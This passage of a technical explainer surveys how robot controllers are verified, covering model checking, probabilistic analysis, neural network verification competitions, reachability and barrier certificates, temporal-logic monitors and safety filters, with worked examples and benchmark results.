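A robot that plans with answer set programming already has most of what it needs for a simpler kind of check. Instead of asking the solver for actions that reach the goal, an engineer can ask for actions that break a property. For the rule about lifting supports, this takes two lines in place of the goal:

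- violated ← holds(in_hand(robot, A), I), holds(on(B, A), I)
- ← not violated

Under the first rule, the arm has violated the property if at some step I it holds an object A with B on top. The second rule has no head, so it is a constraint that eliminates every candidate solution in which the arm has not violated the property. If I can range from 0 to n, any answer set describes a run of at most n steps that violates the property.

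Without the axiom about objects below others, the solver finds a run at n = 1 that breaks the property, but it finds none once the axiom is added. This proves that no run of up to n steps breaks the property, though longer runs might still break it. For instance, if a robot's battery lasts for 20 moves, a search of 10 steps will never find the run in which the battery goes flat.

In this version, the solver can choose any action that the axioms allow. To check a particular controller, the engineer adds rules that fix the controller's actions and lets the solver choose what happens in the world, such as whether a grasp slips.

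Sometimes a bounded search can prove a property for all runs. The block scene has fourteen states, and a shortest route to any of them never repeats a state, so it takes at most 13 steps. If the solver finds no violation at n = 13, there is none in a run of any length. But this argument is of little use for a household with 10²⁵ possible states.

Induction can prove a property even when there are too many states to check one by one. The engineer uses the solver to search for a single step from a state that satisfies the property to one that violates it, whether or not the robot can reach the first state. If no such step exists and the initial state satisfies the property, no run can violate it. This works for the arm because it can pick up an object only when nothing is on top of it, and putting an object down empties the gripper. Other properties may fail this test even though they are true,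 because the step the solver finds may start from a state the robot could never reach.

To check liveness, the engineer instead asks for a run that returns to an earlier state without the ball ever having been on the orange block. The run must loop because a finite run without a loop cannot show that the ball will never reach the orange block. At n = 2, the solver finds such a run, in which the blue block is shuffled.

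### Contracts between a robot's parts

Engineers can make a large proof more manageable by splitting it up. Dennis and colleagues do this when a second robot, which lifts rubble, joins the search robot. They check each robot's program separately, so AJPF never has to search the two together. They check that the searcher sends a message when it believes it has found someone, and that the lifter frees the person when it receives such a message. If every message arrives, then whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe that the person is free.

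A more cautious lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. Dennis and colleagues could not prove that this lifter will ever believe the person is free, because its sensors may never report a clear area. They could prove that once the lifter believes it knows where the person is, it will eventually intend to free them, unless it already believes they are free.

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to the parts of a single robot. It uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. Engineers first simplify the network of nodes by hand, then write a contract for each remaining node that states what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. Inference rules combine these contracts into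 properties of the whole robot.

The block-stacking arm might have these contracts:

| Node | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The lights are on | Reported positions are within 5 mm of the true ones |
| Planner | Reported positions are within 10 mm | It orders a pick-up only if nothing is on the object |
| Gripper | Each order names one object | It lifts only the object named |

The camera's guarantee is stronger than the planner's assumption, so it satisfies that assumption. If a new camera is accurate only to 15 mm, the engineers can see that its guarantee no longer satisfies the planner's assumption, and they need not check the gripper again. Writing out the contracts also shows that the proof must assume the scene does not change between the planner's order and the lift, because somebody could put a cup on the block in that time.

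Engineers can then check each node with the method that suits it. Luckcuck and colleagues expect them to test components that use machine learning and to verify a planner mathematically. This is practical, but the conclusion about the whole robot then depends partly on tests, so combining the contracts does not fully prove it. Their tool VANDA therefore also turns the contracts into monitors that check whether they hold while the robot runs.

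Some of the same researchers had found a single method insufficient in earlier work on an inspection rover. A model checker could not verify the route planner on grids larger than 4 × 4, so they switched to a proof method that covered grids of every size, but they had to simplify the planner to use it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar mix of methods for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables, with separate checks for the neural networks that interpret sonar data and for parts of the overall control system.

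### How likely is a failure?

Grippers slip and sensors give wrong readings, so an agent often cannot satisfy a property in every run. Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a run satisfies the property. When the agent's own choices are fixed, the usual model is a Markov chain, which gives each transition a probability.

Suppose that each time the arm tries to pick something up, it succeeds with probability 0.9. With probability 0.08 the object slips but stays where it was, so the arm can try again. With probability 0.02 the object falls on the floor, out of reach. Let x be the probability that the arm eventually picks the object up. It either succeeds at once or slips and is back where it started, so

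x = 0.9 + 0.08x, which gives x = 0.9 / 0.92 ≈ 0.978

To finish its task, the arm has to pick up two objects, the blue block and the ball. If putting things down always works, the probability that the ball ends up on the orange block is 0.978², or about 0.957. This meets a requirement of at least 0.95, which engineers write as P≥0.95[◇on(ball, orange)].

This answer depends on the individual probabilities of slips and falls. If each is 0.05, the arm still succeeds on 90% of its attempts, but the probability of finishing drops to about 0.90, which does not meet the requirement. An engineer who measured only the success rate could not distinguish this case from the previous one.

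If the agent can choose freely between plans, the model becomes a Markov decision process, and the checker computes the lowest and highest probabilities over all possible choices. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) applies both kinds of model to a boat that searches for mines. In one version, the boat could choose whether to return to missed areas immediately or at the end of the mission, and the minimum probability of finishing within 100 steps was 0.636. In a version without free choices, the probability was 0.639.

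The two models had 270,268 and 157,072 states. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, built each in about 38 seconds and answered the question in about two. The satellite checks involved far fewer states but took far longer. The programs and computers differed, but PRISM also had the advantage of working on a compact model generated from the agent's program, while AJPF had to execute the code. Izzo and colleagues suggest that the boat could reuse its model during a mission to choose the plan most likely to succeed.

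Such results can also become part of the written case for a robot's safety. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) automates this for a mail delivery robot. One requirement is that the robot's probability of running out of power be below 0.5. The tools translate the requirement for PRISM and attach the result to the claim it supports. That threshold would be very lenient for a working robot, but the procedure would be the same for a stricter threshold.

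### Sampling runs, and the CONVINCE project

When a model is too large to search completely, statistical model checking simulates many random runs and estimates how often the property holds. CONVINCE, a European project that ran from October 2022 to March 2026 according to the University of Birmingham, used this method for much of its verification. *Towards a Verifiable Toolchain for Robotics* (Street, Warsame and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's aim as a set of tools for building robot decision-making systems that are "fully verified". The test cases were a vacuum cleaner, an assembly robot and a museum guide.

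In the project's survey of 60 people who build autonomous systems, 88% relied on simulation and only 15% used model checking, although 78% felt a need for more systematic testing or verification.

*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that translates a model of a robot's software into a form that a statistical model checker can use. The researchers applied it to the assembly robot, which should start a recovery routine in time if it drops a block. The checker estimated the probability of correct behaviour at 0.499. Simulated runs showed that the robot failed because it checked whether the block had fallen only before starting to move it, and in the model half of the blocks fell during the move. The researchers changed one element of the controller so that the robot kept checking, and the estimate rose to 1. Each check by the model checker took less than a second.

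An estimate of 1 is weaker than a proof. The researchers asked for 95% confidence and an error of at most 0.01, for which a standard formula requires about 18,400 runs. A sample of that size would have about an 83% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs. However, the method scales better than a checker that searches every state. In a test with a robot in a grid, it was slower on grids up to about 110 squares wide, but its running time grew in proportion to the grid's width, while the other checker's grew exponentially.

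The result also concerns a hand-written model. Street and colleagues accept that nothing formally guarantees that such models match the software they describe, so their design adds monitors that check for differences while the robot runs. By September 2024, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project had released its first tools and tried the verification software on simplified versions of the three test cases. The project has produced useful open-source tools and, in the 2025 work on the assembly robot, found and fixed a real design fault in a model, but it has not yet fully verified a robot.

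## How can a learned controller be proved to meet a property?

AJPF can search a BDI agent's program because the program has separate states and named beliefs, such as the cruise control agent's belief that it is safe. A neural network in the same car would receive the distance to the car in front as a number. A number between 0 and 1 can take about a billion values in the usual 32-bit format, so five such inputs have around 10⁴⁵ combinations, too many to check one by one. The network also has no "safe" belief or other internal part with a stated meaning that a property could refer to. Engineers therefore state properties in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, or the physical state of the car or robot, and prove them for whole ranges of inputs at once.

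### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a tiny network sets the speed of a robot arm. Its input x is the distance to the target, from 0 to 1 metre, and its output y is a speed in metres per second:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a common building block of neural networks. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The property to prove is that y ≤ 0.8 for every x from 0 to 1.

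The simplest method, interval bounds, works out a range for each part of the formula in turn.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 |
| x − 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| y | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The upper bound of 1 is too high to prove the property, but this is a false alarm. For y to be 1, the first ReLU would have to be 1, which requires x = 1, and the second would have to be 0, which requires x ≤ 0.5. No x meets both conditions, but the method still gives a bound of 1 because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently.

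Two changes give a proof. The first is to split the range at x = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on. The second is to keep each term as an expression in x instead of reducing it to a range:

- For x from 0 to 0.5, y = x − 0 = x, which is at most 0.5.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

So the speed never exceeds 0.5. One split would not have been enough with interval bounds alone, which still give y ≤ 1 on the upper half. A further split at x = 0.75 would lower that bound to 0.75, so plain intervals can also prove the property with more pieces.

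### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Verification tools automate both changes. In linear bound propagation, the tool encloses each neuron's value between two straight-line expressions, one that is never above it and one that is never below it. If a ReLU's input z is always positive or always negative over the range, the enclosure is exact. If z can have either sign, the neuron is unstable, and straight lines can only approximate its bend. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(z), so for the arm's network

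y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

With α = 0 this gives y ≤ x, and the false alarm returns. With α = 1 it gives y ≤ 0.5, which proves the property without any splitting. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that tools find good slopes by gradient methods, which are also used to train networks. Every permitted slope gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can delay a proof but cannot produce a false one.

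In a larger network, the errors from many unstable neurons add up, and even the best slopes may leave the bounds too loose. Branch and bound then divides the problem:

1. Compute bounds over the whole range of inputs. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, look for a particular input that breaks the property. If there is one, report it as a counterexample.
3. If the search finds none, split the problem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by treating an unstable neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately.
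4. Repeat these steps for each part.

The property is proved once the bounds show that it holds in every part. A network with 300 ReLU neurons could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of "on" and "off" neurons. Verifying a neural network is NP-complete (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*), so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. Tools depend on good bounds to handle huge numbers of combinations at once, and they check many parts in parallel on graphics processors. A narrow range of inputs also helps, because fewer neurons can be either on or off within it.

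### From days to seconds

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early landmark. It extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, to networks with ReLUs. They tested it on 45 networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the encounter and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. One property they checked was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

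Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

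| Network | Parameters | Time limit per case | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advice | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Camera-based steering for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 15 minutes on average | 60 of 60 |
| Indoor object recognition for robots (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 3.5 minutes on average | 99 of 100 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
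| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is almost 2,000 times the size of the transformers, yet the tool settled all the VGG16 cases. Transformers use attention, an operation that is harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. Difficulty also depends on the choice of cases, since some VGG16 cases change only a single pixel, while the transformer benchmark excludes cases that a basic method could already prove.

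A proof may also cover very little. In the MetaRoom cases, the network must keep giving the same label while a robot's camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre, but the camera on a working robot will shake by more than that.

Verification tools also have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 cases with no recorded errors. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

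A false proof is much harder to detect than a false counterexample, which anyone can expose by running the network on it. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. ACT may be better at transformers, but the benchmark can't confirm this because its designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, leaving little that could contradict a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce checkable proofs, which would largely solve this problem.

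### From one decision to a whole movement

All these results concern a single decision. A robot makes many in a row, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next. The arm's network never commands more than 0.5 metres per second, but the arm could still hit something at that speed. To rule this out, engineers need a model of how the robot moves. Akinwande and colleagues use the following form, with one symbol changed here:

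x′ = x + (F(x) + M·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here x is the present state, such as positions and speeds, and x′ is the next one. F(x) describes how the state would change without the controller, u(x) is the network's output, and M describes how that output acts on the state. ε is a disturbance, and δ is the length of the time step.

The tool starts from a set of possible initial states and computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the robot could be in after one step. It then uses that set to compute another for the second step, and so on. If none of these reachable sets overlaps the unsafe states, the robot is safe for every step computed. If one of them lies entirely inside the goal, the robot is certain to reach the goal.

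The sets usually include states that the robot can't reach, and this excess can grow with every step. Suppose a gripper is up to 1 cm to either side of its target, and the network corrects half the error x at each step, so the next error is x′ = x − 0.5x = 0.5x. A tool that bounds the error and the correction separately gets [−1, 1] for the error and [−0.5, 0.5] for the correction, so its bound on the next error is 1.5 cm. After ten steps its bound is 58 cm, while the true error is at most 0.001 cm.

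Keeping the expression 0.5x, as in the small network, prevents this. But the shape of the sets can cause a similar problem, called the wrapping effect. Suppose a tool stores every set as an upright box, and the motion turns a square of states by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the turned square has twice its area. After eight turns, the true set is back where it started, but the box has 256 times its area.

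Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, treats the whole run as one large network. It can keep linear expressions across time steps and split the set of states at any step, including the start. They tested it on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, with time divided into discrete steps. The property was true in eight, and CLIPPER proved it in six of those. CLIPPER took half a second to prove the property for the adaptive cruise control problem, while CORA, an established tool, took a minute. On a problem in which a vehicle turns, CORA was about six times as fast, probably because CLIPPER stores its sets as boxes.

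Sasaki and colleagues report the 2026 round of this competition, in which the systems move in continuous time. CORA proved the property in 14 of its 23 cases, found violations in seven and left two undecided. One of the proofs, for balancing a pole on a cart, covered only a reduced set of starting states. The table lists five of the cases.

| System | Controller's hidden layers | Period covered | Result | Time taken |
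|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind another that brakes | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | Proved | 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor that climbs to a set height | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Proved | 33 s |
| Robot that avoids an obstacle, standard training | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved | 412 s |
| The same robot, robust training | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved | 2.3 s |
| Spacecraft that docks with another | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | Undecided | 95 s |

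Dennis and colleagues' cruise control proof was only about the agent's beliefs, whereas CORA's proof in the first row is about the actual distance to the car in front. However, CORA's proof depends on the equations of motion and covers only five seconds from a narrow range of starting positions and speeds.

The two obstacle-avoiding controllers have networks of the same size, but one proof took about 180 times as long as the other. The shorter proof was for the controller with robust training, which adjusted the network using whole sets of states instead of single points and made its behaviour easier to bound. Engineers who can still choose how to train a controller may benefit more from robust training than from a faster verification tool.

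In the spacecraft case, simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set "explodes over time", so the bounds became too loose to show whether the controller was safe. CORA's seven violations are more informative. Five came from an aircraft collision avoidance system that advises the pilot when to climb or descend. For some starting climb rates, the aircraft could come dangerously close to another even when the pilot followed the advice.

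### Certificates that cover all time

A certificate can cover runs of any length, whereas a reachable set calculated for five seconds covers only those five seconds. The certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state and meets conditions that engineers can check one step at a time. In the conditions below, f(x) is the state that follows x under the learned controller.

A barrier function b certifies safety:

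1. b(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
2. b(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. If b(x) ≤ 0, then b(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The first and third conditions ensure that b is never positive during a run. The second makes b positive in every unsafe state, so the robot never enters one. The same induction argument proved the block-stacking arm safe. For the gripper that halves its error, suppose that an error of 2 cm or more is unsafe. Then b(x) = |x| − 1 meets all three conditions. It is at most 0 for the initial errors and at least 1 for the unsafe ones, and it cannot rise because the error shrinks.

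A Lyapunov function V certifies that the robot approaches a target state:

1. V(x) = 0 at the target.
2. V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region considered.
3. V(f(x)) < V(x) at every state in the region except the target.

Engineers usually choose a region of the form V(x) ≤ c, which the robot cannot leave because V never rises. If the region is closed and bounded, and V and f are continuous, the robot gets arbitrarily close to the target. For the gripper, V(x) = x² works because (0.5x)² is a quarter of x². This proves a liveness property, for example that the error will eventually be below a tenth of a millimetre.

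Finding such a function for a real robot is difficult, so researchers often train a second neural network to act as the certificate. Manganaris and colleagues warn that training does not guarantee the conditions, because it penalises violations only at sampled states and the function may still break a condition between them. A verifier therefore has to check the learned function over the whole region. Researchers can use any counterexample it finds to improve the function, then check again.

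The 2026 competition included such checks. One set of 12 concerned safety certificates that had to hold everywhere in a bounded state space with two to six dimensions. Three tools settled all 12, and half of the certificates were invalid. Another set of 80 concerned a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Two tools settled all 80, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. To keep the problem manageable, its designers had replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to the original equations.

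Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the unsafe states. It treats control as a game against the worst possible disturbance and calculates the states from which the controller can still avoid the unsafe ones. During operation, the robot can check whether its current state is in this set. The traditional method divides the state space into a grid, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, four state variables need 10⁸ grid points, and a quadrotor's twelve need 10²⁴. Neural networks can approximate the set for larger systems, but an approximation is not a proof without a bound on its error.

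### Why "a person" is hard to define in pixels

Suppose a robot arm must stop whenever a person's hand is under its gripper. "Stop" is easy to define as an output speed of 0. The verifier also needs a definition of the inputs the rule applies to, which are all images showing a hand under the gripper. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and nobody has a formula for which combinations of them show a hand.

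Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) argue in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that a formal specification for a learned component is hard to write and may be impossible for some tasks. Their example is the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. A second network could be used to define a concept such as "a hand". This would make the property precise, but if that network failed to recognise a hand in a glove, the proof would not cover gloved hands.

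Most verified properties of image classifiers are local robustness properties. The engineer takes a photograph that someone has already labelled and proves that small changes to its pixels do not alter the network's answer. In the transformer benchmark, each colour value could change by one step on a scale of 255. The proof covers only images almost identical to that photograph. If the photograph shows a hand, the proof does not extend to a photograph of another hand, or of the same hand from another angle.

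Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, a specification could require a moving car to keep a minimum distance from any object. This rule is much easier to write down because it can be stated without referring to pixels or people. But if the car relies on a camera, the proof still has to connect the distances in the rule to the images the network receives.

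One way to make that connection is to put an image generator in front of the controller, as the taxiing-aircraft benchmark does. The generator produces a camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. Together, the generator and controller form one network with four inputs, two of which have a clear physical meaning, so engineers can state properties about the aircraft's position. The benchmark grew out of *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), which studies controllers that act continuously instead of at fixed intervals. The paper approximates the network with linear pieces, each with a margin of error. In the 2026 competition, nine tools confirmed the margins in 59 of 60 cases and found a violation in the other.

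These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce images of a person on the taxiway, the proofs provide no evidence about what the controller would do if one appeared.

The vision–language–action models in recent household robots are far larger than the systems in either competition. They often have billions of parameters, over ten thousand times as many as the small vision transformers, which classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Manganaris and colleagues report that many verification tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks with simple activations. Researchers have begun to work on verifying transformers, but robot policies that use them, or that generate movements by diffusion, are still often too complex for current tools.

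Besides scale, another difficulty listed in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* is the limited range of properties that engineers can express about neural networks. Even a tool fast enough for a vision–language–action model would need a definition of the images and instructions that a rule covers, and a model of the home or workplace where the robot moves. A proof of local robustness for one image and one instruction might become feasible much sooner, but it would fall far short of proving that the robot never injures anyone.

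## What can be checked from individual runs?

When a controller is too complex to prove correct, engineers can still record what the robot does, check each run against a rule, and step in when the robot's next action seems likely to break that rule. How much engineers can learn from a set of runs that follow the rule depends on how they chose those runs.

### Scoring a run by its margin

A true-or-false verdict doesn't show how close a run came to failure. A robot that stays 2 m from people all day passes, and so does one that comes within a millimetre of the minimum allowed distance. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends temporal logic to measured quantities such as distances and forces. Manganaris and colleagues explain that it allows time limits on operators such as □ and ◇, and gives each run a numerical robustness score as well as a verdict.

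The simplest STL statement compares a measurement with a threshold, such as "the distance d is at least 0.5 m". Its robustness at one moment is the margin, d − 0.5. Larger formulas combine these margins:

- "not p" reverses the sign of p's margin;
- "p and q" takes the smaller margin, and "p or q" the larger;
- □p takes the smallest margin over the period;
- ◇p takes the largest.

Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.5 m from a person, and the measured distances are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 m. The margins are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 m, so the run's robustness, which is the smallest margin, is 0.1 m. The run satisfies the rule, and every measurement could be wrong by almost 0.1 m without changing that result. If the next measurement is 0.45 m, the robustness falls to −0.05 m and the run breaks the rule.

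The score covers only the moments when the robot took a measurement. A robot moving at 1 m/s and measuring twice a second could come as close as 0.35 m between two readings of 0.6 m.

Robustness also has the units of whatever the rule measures, so scores for different rules are hard to compare. A contact force 1 N over its limit scores −1, while a robot 0.4 m too close to someone scores only −0.4. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, put violations on a common scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is severe, but caution that equal scores do not mean equal harm. With a limit of 200 N and a severe level of 400 N, a force of 201 N scores 0.005 and one of 500 N scores 1. A carried object tilted by 20° scores 0.33, because its limit is 15° and its severe level is 30°.

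### Searching for a bad run

Falsification uses robustness to search for a run with a negative score. An engineer decides what may vary, such as where a person stands, and a program simulates one run after another, using the scores to choose what to try next. For example, the robot might score 0.4 m when the person stands 3 m from its path and 0.15 m when they stand 2 m away. The program then tries closer positions and finds a run at 1.6 m that scores −0.05 m. The engineer can replay this counterexample to find out what went wrong.

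A search that finds no failure does not prove that the untried runs are free of failures, because a failure may depend on something the search never varied, such as whether the person wears a reflective jacket. The program can also miss a failure by following the scores towards a run that is worse than similar runs but still acceptable.

If 100 random test runs contain no violation, an engineer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of runs drawn in the same way would break the rule. Falsification doesn't support even this conclusion, because the program chooses its runs deliberately.

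### Scoring a robot from the outside

A regulator may have to judge a robot without seeing its software. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this, called SAFE-SMART in an earlier version. The regulator writes rules in ordinary language, translates them into signal temporal logic (STL) and scores recorded runs against them. The designers then use the scores to retrain the robot's policy.

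One rule says that a car which leaves the track must return within 60 time steps:

□(off track → ◇[0,60] on track)

The method has two main metrics. The Total Robustness Value describes overall performance, and the Largest Robustness Value is, despite its name, the lowest score in any run. The paper defines the Total Robustness Value as a sum, but its published figures are evidently averages. Before retraining, 92 of 100 runs scored −19 on the track rule. Those 92 scores add up to −1,748, but the paper reports a Total Robustness Value of −17.4.

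Sakano and colleagues tested a car in the video game Mario Kart and a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The table compares the policies before and after retraining.

| Rule | Runs that satisfied it | Average robustness | Worst robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: stay below 90 km/h | 30% → 83% | −0.13 → 10.08 | −12 → −10 |
| Car: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% → 99% | −17.4 → 0.8 | −19 → −19 |
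| Car: do not accelerate during a sharp turn | 87% → 95% | −0.06 → 0.55 | −2.14 → −2.14 |
| TurtleBot: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9% → 36% | −0.01 → −0.005 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| TurtleBot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% → 54% | −0.40 → −0.14 | −1.66 → −0.88 |
| TurtleBot: leave an obstacle's vicinity within 50 steps | 45% → 67% | 0.02 → 0.1 | −0.23 → −0.22 |

Each of the six rules held in more runs after retraining, but for three of them the worst violation was no milder. The paper reports an average gain of 43.8 percentage points. That figure seems to include a gain of 53 points for the TurtleBot's sharp turns, but the results show 27. With 27, the average is 39.5.

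Part of the TurtleBot's improvement may come from more training. Its first policy was under-trained, and the second had a few hundred extra training episodes as well as new rewards. On the physical robot, both policies reached the goal, and the second took a smoother path.

Robustness is of little use for a yes-or-no condition such as the track rule. The car is either on the track or off it, so the formula has no margin to measure, and all the violating runs scored −19. The score wouldn't help a falspification program recognise that a car had nearly left the track, but it would if the rule were about the distance to the edge.

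Sakano and colleagues call their method verification, but it examines only a sample of runs. They leave the search for rare failures to other methods.

### Monitors and their three verdicts

A runtime monitor has to leave a rule undecided until the steps so far determine whether it has been satisfied or violated. Suppose a robot is 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and then 0.45 m from a person, and has not reached its charging dock by step 3.

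| Step | Always at least 0.5 m away | At least 0.5 m away up to step 2 | Eventually at the dock | At the dock by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 1 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2 | Undecided | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
| 3 | Violated | Satisfied | Undecided | Violated |

As with the ball and the orange block, the monitor can report a violation of "eventually reach the dock" only if the rule has a deadline. Without one, the robot might still reach the dock at the next step.

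To build a monitor, engineers can translate the rule into an automaton like those used in model checking. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, do this for the rule that a robot must hold an object stably until it releases it:

□(grasped → (stable U released))

Here U means "until". The automaton stays in an accepting state while the robot holds nothing, and moves to a second state when a grasp begins. It returns to the first state after a clean release. If the grasp becomes unstable, the automaton enters a rejecting state that it cannot leave. The monitor's verdict is "violated" in that state and "undecided" in the other two.

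Because the rejecting state is permanent, such a monitor cannot count a second slip or detect that the robot has regained its grip. Huang and colleagues therefore add a recovery condition to each rule and reset the automaton when the robot meets it. Some of their rules use "eventually", such as the rule that a released object must eventually settle. Their logic is for finite runs, so the required event must happen by the end of the run.

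Monitors can also check the assumptions behind a proof. The proof that the search robot finds its human assumes that the human stays in one square. A monitor can detect when the human moves and signal to the robot that the guarantee no longer holds. *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes this use and adds that a monitor sometimes has to predict a failure. A warning that a drone's battery is empty comes too late, so the monitor needs a model of the battery to predict whether the drone can still get home.

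### Successful runs that break the rules

Researchers have recently applied such rules to vision–language–action models in two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO (mostly tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa365 (set in kitchens). Both normally record only whether the robot completed its task.

Fan and colleagues scored 24 policies on up to eight rules, including limits on contact force, on the tilt of carried objects and on how far the robot may push other objects. On LIBERO, 15 policies completed more than 90% of their tasks on average, yet 18% to 28% of their runs broke a rule. In the kitchens, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful runs broke a rule. The most successful kitchen policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9% of its tasks but obeyed all the applicable rules in only 50.1% of its runs.

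Some limits are strict. Pushing another object by more than 5 mm counts as a violation, and in one task every successful run by every policy broke a rule, so the task or the rule may be flawed. The simulator also models brief impacts inaccurately. The absolute rates are therefore less reliable than the finding that success and safety often diverge.

Huang and colleagues counted violations per opportunity, so that a policy does not look safe just because it attempts little. Across seven policies, failed runs had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones. On LIBERO, the more successful policies were also safer. On RoboCasa365 the relationship seemed to reverse, but with only five policies the reversal was not statistically significant. Their monitors read exact positions and contacts from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors.

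Such scores can help train a policy. Fan and colleagues used theirs to train one policy towards safe successes rather than unsafe ones. In one group of tabletop tasks, this raised the policy's share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs.

A monitor may be too slow to prevent the harm it detects. In Fan and colleagues' LIBERO results, excessive force typically lasted a single control step and came with little warning. To prevent it, a robot has to check an action before carrying it out.

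### Replacing an unsafe action

Several kinds of program can intercept a policy's actions before they reach the robot's motors and replace those that seem unsafe. How well each program works is limited by how accurately it models what an action will do.

| Method | What replaces a rejected action | Model it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Another action that keeps to the rule | The relevant states and transitions |
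| Barrier filter | The closest action that keeps enough margin | Obstacle positions and shapes, and how commands move the robot |
| Reachability filter | An action from a controller that avoids failure | Equations of motion and a definition of failure, or data from which to learn them |
| Outcome check with retreat | A short backward movement, then a new attempt | A prediction of what the proposed movement will do |

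A shield for the block-stacking arm would reject a command to lift the orange block while its model showed the blue one on top. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots whose plans come from a language model. A solver checks each plan against stated conditions before the robot starts, and monitors check those conditions again during the run.

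A barrier filter uses the same kind of function as a barrier certificate, but enforces its condition during the run instead of proving it beforehand. For the 0.5 m rule, let h = d − 0.5, which is positive while the robot is far enough away. The filter might allow h to shrink by at most half at each step. At 0.6 m, h is 0.1, so the robot may come at most 5 cm closer. If the policy commands a move of 8 cm, the filter reduces it to 5 cm. At the next step it allows 2.5 cm, and so on, so the robot never crosses the limit. This works only if the person stands still, the measurements are right and the robot can slow down as the filter requires.

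A reachability filter applies Hamilton–Jacobi reachability while the robot is running. It computes

V(s) = min{h(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a))}

where f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a. V(s) is the best robustness that any controller could still achieve from s for the rule that h must never be negative. A negative value means that it is already too late to avoid breaking the rule.

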